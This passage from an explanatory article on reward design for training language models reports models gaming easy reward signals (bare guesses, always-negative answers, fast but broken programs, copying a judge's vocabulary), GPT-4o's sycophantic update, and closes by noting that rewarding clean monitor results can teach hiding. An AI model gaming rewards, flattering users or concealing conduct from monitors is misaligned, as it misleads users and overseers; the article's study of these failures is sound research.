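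Li and colleagues also tried penalising the models for moving away from their original behaviour. A small penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one kept the models from learning much.

### Why the minimum rule failed too

The minimum rule rewards an answer only if it is both correct and short, so a wrong answer gets nothing for brevity. With the brevity signal, it still did about as badly as equal weights.

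The likely reason is that the minimum rule also gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long. A bare guess by the 4B model is right about 20 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.2, while a careful solution of 300 tokens gets nothing. A careful solution under 200 tokens would do better than a guess. Under the conditional rule, 33 percent of the 4B model's answers were both correct and short. Under the minimum rule, training apparently led the model to guess before it had produced such solutions.

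With negative answers, the minimum rule can give a reward only on the 5 percent of problems whose true answer is negative. The 1.7B model had little to learn from and stalled at 0.387. The 4B model started giving negative answers to most problems and ended at 0.051.

### Length penalties in other experiments

Other researchers have had similar trouble with length penalties. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes a run that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.2 for length. The model performed poorly and its output collapsed, even though a correct answer always scored at least 0.8 and a wrong one never scored more than 0. Cancellation may be partly responsible, because when all the answers in a group are wrong, only length separates them, and the division then removes the factor of 0.2. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also describes sudden drops in length and accuracy when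 developers add length penalties to GRPO.

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, standardise each signal separately and then apply the weights. This preserves the weights in the group of 8 with no correct answer, where a short answer would score 0.17 with a brevity weight of 0.1 and 0.87 with a weight of 0.5. They still found that models often concentrated on an objective that was much easier than the others, whatever the weights. Models did better on the most important objective when they received the easy reward only if they met that objective than when the objective just had a larger weight. With this condition in place, changing the weights also had more of the intended effect, so a developer may want to use both.

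Li and colleagues tested separate standardisation with equal weights, and it did not help. Pass@4 fell to 0.151 and 0.217 with brevity, and to 0.033 and 0.021 with negative answers. But separate standardisation can work when neither signal is so easy to game. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it to train an image generator on two rewards, one for following the user's description and one for producing pictures people prefer. Both measures improved, although training on either one alone had made the other worse.

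### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The rule Li and colleagues propose, which they call trust-anchored gating, gives

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity)/(1 + λ),

where correctness and brevity are each 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the brevity bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns nothing at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1.

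In the group with no correct answers and 2 short ones, all 8 answers now receive zero reward, so training does not favour the short ones. If one long answer is correct, it scores 2.65 and the other seven score −0.38, whether or not they are short.

A second theorem covers this rule in the same simplified setting. The average update leads the model to solve problems instead of guessing, from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as attempts sometimes succeed. Again, this can take a very long time.

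In the experiments with brevity, the conditional rule scored 0.453 with the 1.7B model and 0.581 with the 4B model, against 0.481 and 0.634 for correctness alone. Answers were 33 percent shorter for the smaller model and 44 percent shorter for the larger one. The size of the bonus, λ, had little effect on the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt, which stayed between 0.25 and 0.28 when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4.

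Pass@4 somewhat understates the loss in accuracy. On a single attempt, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 0.503 to 0.438, so a user who asks once would get 6 or 7 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

The rule also produced many more short wrong answers, even though it gave them no reward. They made up 7 percent of the 1.7B model's answers when only correctness was rewarded and 39 percent under the conditional rule. A model can't always distinguish the problems it will get right from those it won't, so brevity rewarded on problems it can solve may carry over to ones it can't.

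Negative answers did not have this drawback. The model gave them about as often as it did with correctness alone, and its accuracy was nearly the same or slightly better.

### Programs, larger models and easier problems

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test, and the easy signal rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. With equal weights, the models learned to write fast programs that didn't work. Pass@4 fell to 0.096 for the 1.7B model and 0.350 for the 4B model, compared with 0.325 and 0.593 for correctness alone. With the conditional rule, it was 0.355 and 0.595, and the programs also ran about 11 to 14 percent faster than with correctness alone. On one problem, the model trained with equal weights wrote a program that printed a constant without reading the input, while the model trained with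 the conditional rule found a more efficient method.

They also tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With equal weights on correctness and negative answers, it did as well as with correctness alone for most of the training, then dropped to a single-attempt accuracy of 0.044. A short test would not have shown this collapse. The model ended at 0.711 with the conditional rule and 0.708 with correctness alone. The gap between equal weights and the conditional rule was smaller when the second measure was brevity. The run with equal weights was unstable and ended at 0.579, while the conditional rule reached 0.663.

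The conditional rule lowered accuracy more when two models from another family, Llama, were trained with the brevity signal. The problems were easier for these models, which solved about half on a single attempt before training. Training on correctness alone brought both to an accuracy of 0.766, while the conditional rule brought the smaller model to 0.657 and the larger to 0.627. Equal weights reduced the smaller model to bare guesses, with an accuracy between 0.26 and 0.29. The larger model reached between 0.55 and 0.62 with equal weights, not much worse than with the conditional rule, because it had learned to do some reasoning within the length limit.

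Li and colleagues report results for the 0.9 weight only for the two small Qwen models on hard maths problems. If their explanation of the cancellation is right, this weight should work better on problems a model often solves, because few groups would then contain no correct answer. Their evidence against a heavy weight on correctness is therefore strongest for hard tasks.

The easy signals were also artificial. A bonus that switches on at exactly 200 tokens creates an all-or-nothing incentive, whereas many real length penalties rise gradually. The negative-answer signal is almost unrelated to answer quality, and a developer who noticed it would remove it, but it is still a fair imitation of a grading fault that nobody has noticed.

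### Correct answers that training discourages

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that, in a weighted sum, other signals can push a correct answer's score below the group average. Training then makes that answer less likely. A condition prevents wrong answers from earning the bonus, but it doesn't fully solve this problem.

*DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. A length penalty that applies only to correct answers reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answers get a reward of 0. The longest correct answer's score falls from 1 to −0.17.

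The same can happen under Li and colleagues' rule. Suppose 5 of 8 answers are correct and short, one is correct but long, and 2 are wrong. With λ = 1, the average reward is about 0.69, so the long correct answer, which earns 0.5, scores −0.44. The developer may want this on a problem with a short solution. But if the model also starts giving short answers to problems that need long ones, its accuracy falls, which may help explain why the Llama models lost accuracy when trained to be brief.

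*SmartThinker* (2026) therefore recalculates the length coefficient for each group so that no correct answer scores below average. The coefficient can be no higher than the share of wrong answers divided by the difference between the average length reward and the lowest one. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and that difference is 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If only 5 percent are wrong and the difference is the same, the limit is 0.1. This makes the length penalty smaller when nearly every answer is right and length would otherwise decide the scores.

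### A search agent that looked better as it got worse

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a collapse with signals chosen for a practical project. The project trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

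- the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, called F1, which runs from 0 to 1
- a bonus for using words found in the retrieved documents
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating searches
- a penalty for badly formed commands

At step 500 the agent matched the correct answer exactly on 26.8 percent of test questions. By step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50, and about 88 percent of its answers seemed to be supported by the documents. But exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed and the agent's output became extremely long. Verma doubled the maximum length in case the limit was the cause, but the run collapsed again by step 1,416.

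Accuracy had therefore been falling for at least 300 steps before the collapse, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. Verma blames the form of the reward, in which each part was scored separately, so the agent could get the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering more questions correctly. Changing the weights would only have changed which parts were worth pursuing.

The remedy was to multiply the other four parts by a gate that depends on F1:

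reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties).

Here σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one with an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect one. If the other parts add up to 0.6, a completely wrong answer scores 0.6 under the weighted sum and 0 with the gate. A perfect answer scores 1.6 under the sum and 1.44 with the gate.

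The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers. An agent that repeats the same search twenty times and then answers wrongly loses nothing for the repetition. For agents that use websites, Verma advises that penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and loops should always apply, while a bonus for finishing in fewer steps should depend on success or verified progress. This avoids part of the problem.

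Verma's later comparisons support the gate less strongly than the original collapse does. A run without the gate did worse but did not collapse. A run with F1 as its only reward did collapse, after the agent began to search far too often. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found correctness alone to be the reliable option. Verma suggests that with several different signals, a model can still learn from the others when one stops separating good answers from bad.

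The size of the improvement is uncertain. Early tests used only about 36 questions from each dataset. Two later tests used 500 from each, and the best version averaged 30.8 percent in one and 23.1 percent in the other. Verma does not resolve this conflict but finds that the same version ranks first in both.

### Which measure to trust

Developers already use such conditions. *Think Right* (2025) gives a length reward only if the final answer is correct. *SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches only when the answer is fully correct, partly so that a model doesn't stop searching before it has learned to search well. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies a bonus for search effort by the answer's score.

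Under a condition, a model learns nothing until it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 99 percent of groups of 8 attempts contain no correct answer and leave the model unchanged. Verma recommends first training such a model on worked examples or giving partial credit. Partial credit needs some care, because the condition then lets through some reward for answers that are only partly right.

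The developer must also choose which measure the others will depend on. Li and colleagues propose a test for when the choice isn't obvious. They train a copy of the model on each signal alone for 300 steps and measure how far its output moves from what the original model would have written. The original model almost never uses a trick such as always giving a negative number, so learning one changes the output a lot. Training on the easy signals moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, and the test picked correctness every time.

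This is a sensible precaution against Campbell's law, because it tests each measure under pressure before the developer relies on it. However, 300 steps may not be enough for a model to find a harder trick, and Li and colleagues accept that a small change in output doesn't prove that a measure is sound. Their rule also applies only when one measure deserves priority, not when several matter equally or none is trustworthy.

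Maths problems have known answers and programs can be run against tests, so correctness is unusually hard to fake in these experiments. In *LexiHorizon*, another language model judges the answer on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. If the agent learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, it would earn both the answer reward and the search bonus. The condition would then protect the bonus only to the extent that the judge could recognise wrong answers.

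## Does adding a harder-to-game reward help an AI system?

Li and colleagues started with a sound reward, correctness, and added an easy one. Developers often have to start with signals that a model can game, because no program can check whether a reply to a request for advice is good. They hope that adding a signal that is harder to game will limit gaming of the others. The reward rises both when the model improves and when it finds a trick, so the useful evidence of whether this works comes from measures that weren't part of the reward.

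### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. Despite its name, the primary signal is Q in the notation used so far, and the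 users' ratings are P.

A made-up example shows how a small change in weight could have had such a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the older signal but 6 points higher on the signal from users. If the older signal has weight w and the user signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's net advantage is 6(1 − w) − 2w, or 6 − 8w, so training favours it once w falls below 0.75. Suppose w starts at 0.82 and two changes each reduce it by 0.05. Training still favours the frank answer after either change alone, which leaves w at 0.77, but favours the flattering one after both, which leave it at 0.72. This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

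OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally did well on the standard tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and chat, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. However, that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly repeated the signal that the update had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to please users should do well on both the trial and the new reward.

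The closest thing to an independent measure was the opinion of expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update therefore failed by an outside measure, but it is less clear how much of the failure came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Testing a version of the update without the ratings would have been better, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The update also shifted weight away from a robust signal, so it doesn't show how much adding one would help.

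A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information. Removing them entirely could worsen results, as removing the phone data did in Björkegren and colleagues' simulations. A developer could instead use them to pick out answers for experts to examine. OpenAI's remedies mostly concern the decision to launch. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testers, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

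### Averaging several reward models

When no automatic check exists, developers often train a reward model. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train another AI model to predict the choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the difference between the two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88 percent chance. But the reward model also learns to reward whatever tended to accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and training an AI system on its scores then produces more of it.

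One defence is to train several reward models from different random starting points and combine their scores. A developer can take the average, or take the lowest score on the principle that an answer should satisfy all of them. Suppose three reward models score four answers:

| Answer | True quality | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
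| Poor, with a phrase that A overrates | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Unusual but excellent | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 | 4 |

With model A alone, the poor answer with the favoured phrase ties for first place. Taking either the average or the lowest of the three models' scores puts it below the plain answer. But all three models overrate the long wrong answer. Its scores are 8, 7 and 8, so any weighted average is at least 7, and no choice of weights can bring it below the plain answer. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, and it also lowers the excellent answer's score to 4 because model C underrates that answer.

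Each reward model's score equals true quality plus an error shared by all the models and a private error of its own. Because the weights add up to 1, weighting can reduce the private errors but leaves the shared error at full size. If both kinds of error are typically 2 points and the private ones are independent, a single model is off by about 2.8 points, an average of five by about 2.2, and an average of a hundred still by about 2. Similarly, combining a teacher's and an examiner's marks doesn't remove the effect of drilling that raises both.

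A shared error, like inflation in pupils' scores, does harm only when it favours some answers over others. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The harm grows as the developer searches harder for high scores. Suppose a model produces a long wrong answer of this kind 1 percent of the time. If the developer draws 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one uses the trick. With 100 answers, the chance is about 63 percent.

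In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that combining reward models helped against reward hacking. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the method reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained five reward models from the same 70-million-parameter network, changing only the random seed, and used the models' average score to train a larger language model. They then scored the language model's answers with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. That score rose from 15.97 to 16.12. Two methods that used one reward model but penalised the language model for departing from its original behaviour reached 16.32 and 16.51.

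The average therefore helped a little on a measure outside the reward. Five copies of one small network probably make many of the same mistakes, so the result may understate what more varied reward models could do. The 8-billion-parameter model is also a learned judge. If it scores confident prose higher, as the small models do, part of the 0.15 gain may not be real.

Developers can also address shared errors by updating the reward model during training. Wang and colleagues describe methods that collect fresh judgements on the AI model's latest answers, so that the reward model is trained on its recent tricks. In some versions the same AI model writes and judges the answers, which removes the cost of human judges. But its judging can then develop the same blind spots as its writing.

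### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues mainly tested a more cautious approach. They assume that the developer has a starting model that behaves acceptably and a flawed reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward on the things the starting model normally does. Many possible true rewards would have that correlation, so they train the model to do as well as it can under whichever one gives it the lowest score.

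The worst case has an exact formula. Let G be the rise in the given reward above the starting model's average, in standard deviations. Let D measure how far the new behaviour has moved from the old (the chi-squared divergence). The true reward, also in standard deviations, must then rise by at least

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²).

D grows quickly when a model starts relying on an action it rarely took before. If the model raises its use of one action from 10 to 20 percent, at the expense of all others, D is 0.11. If the increase is from 1 to 20 percent, D is 3.6, and if the model never took the action before, D is infinite. D − G² is the part of the movement that the given reward doesn't account for.

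This resembles a partial weight, with r setting how much the given reward counts against staying close to the original behaviour. Two possible changes to a model show its effect:

| Change | G | D | Guaranteed gain, r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and direct | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Larger, relying on rare actions | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.46 | −0.52 |

If the given reward is sound, its true correlation r is 1 and the larger change is twice as good as the smaller one. A developer who wrongly assumes that r is 0.4 will choose the smaller change and lose half the possible gain. The model may also never find a good solution that it didn't originally try, such as an unusual proof, because the formula treats unfamiliar actions as potentially disastrous.

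Liu and colleagues tried the method on five tasks with flawed rewards. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that also penalises movement away from the starting behaviour but uses a simpler formula. Training used only the given reward. The results below are for the true one, and higher is better:

| Task | Flaw in the given reward | Starting model | ORPO | Worst-case training |
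|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cars into motorway traffic | Counts speed instead of journey time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Counts cost instead of health risk | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
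| Answering users' requests | Comes from a small reward model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Worst-case training improved the true reward in every task, whereas ORPO made the pandemic policy worse than the one it started from. But in the traffic, tomato and user-request tasks, worst-case training achieved only 65 to 75 percent of ORPO's improvement. This comparison is somewhat unfair to worst-case training, because the ORPO results use the setting that did best on the true reward, and a real developer couldn't choose a setting that way. Liu and colleagues chose r for worst-case training from the worst-case results alone.

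The new formula also deserves less credit than it appears to from the table. Both methods need an estimate of how far behaviour has moved, and in most tasks that estimate comes from another trained network. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly for ORPO, ORPO's results improved to −11.1 on the pandemic task and −48,300 on the insulin task, almost the same as for worst-case training. Better measurement therefore explains nearly all of worst-case training's advantage on those two tasks. On the traffic and tomato tasks, the same change made ORPO's results worse.

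In the traffic task, the method had a far better worst-case score than ORPO (−268 compared with −19,600), but the method trains on this quantity, so it isn't an independent measure. The starting model scores exactly 0 by construction, because every reward in the set has the same average for that model. A score of −268 therefore does not guarantee any improvement over the starting model, although the true reward did improve.

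Results depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each task except answering requests. Only 13 of the 36 resulting models beat the starting model on the true reward, compared with 15 of 36 for ORPO with matching settings. In all four tasks, though, the value they chose without looking at the true reward produced one of the 13.

The paper attributes the poor results at low values of r to excessive caution, but that can't be the whole explanation. A very cautious model should stay close to its starting behaviour, which scored −1,004 on traffic, yet the model trained with r at 0.1 scored −1,428. Training evidently failed to find the safe solution that the formula allows.

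A second version assumes that the developer knows which features matter but not how much each one counts. In the traffic task, these were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The system is trained for the worst combination of weights on these features, so the developer doesn't have to choose a single w. This version scored −675 on traffic, close to ORPO, and −9.9 on the pandemic task, the best result of any method. If the features were right, it guaranteed small improvements of 0.20 and 0.65 standard deviations. The guarantees disappeared when the test used the features of the true reward, such as political cost, because preparing for every weighting of the chosen features doesn't protect anything they leave out.

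All five given rewards were flawed, so these experiments don't directly measure how much caution reduces performance when the reward is sound. The traffic and tomato results suggest that the reduction could be considerable.

### Combining a learned reward with an automatic check

A reward model and an automatic check tend to make different mistakes. The reward model may like a polished answer that is wrong. A check on the final answer catches this, but Wang and colleagues note that it also gives full credit for a lucky guess or invented reasoning. Combining them ought to help where only one is mistaken. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight:

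| Answer to a maths problem | Automatic check | Reward model | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with sound reasoning | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Right by luck, with polished but invented reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, with polished reasoning | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The reward model alone can't separate the two polished answers, and adding the check ranks the wrong one last. But the lucky guess still scores 0.2(1 − w) higher than the sound answer, where w is the weight on the check, so raising w shrinks the guess's lead but never reverses it. Li and colleagues showed that the weight can also cancel out when every answer in a group is wrong.

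A third signal can cover what the first two miss. Wang and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each step of a solution, so they can penalise an invalid step that happens to lead to the right answer. They also describe training that treats harmlessness as a separate requirement instead of adding it to the helpfulness score, much as Dutch pupils must reach a minimum average on the national exams.

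In a case that Wahi reports, an AI system scored much higher with a learned judge without improving on a more factual measure. The system had to identify defects and explain its reasons, and another model judged the explanations. To improve the system, the developer revised its written instructions without retraining it. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change.

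The case doesn't test a combined reward, but the effect of one can be calculated. The revision would still have raised the total by about 28 points if precision had counted for half the score, and by 5.7 points if precision had a weight of 0.9. Any revision that found more real defects would have become more attractive by comparison.

Counting explanations only for real defects would have helped less against this trick. It would have stopped the system from gaining credit for explaining false defects, but the system could still have used the copied vocabulary to raise its score on real ones. If 60 percent of the reported defects were real and the vocabulary worked equally well on all of them, the revision would still have gained about 34 points.

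The factual measure also has to be correct. Wahi mentions a separate incident in which corrupted labels led the optimisation to delete correct compliance rules. Giving such labels more weight would have increased the reward for deleting the rules.

Precision revealed the copied vocabulary because the revision had not targeted precision. Because of Campbell's law, a developer with several good measures has a reason to keep at least one of them out of training. The same is true of monitors that look for misconduct, because rewarding a model when a monitor finds nothing can teach the model to hide what it is doing.
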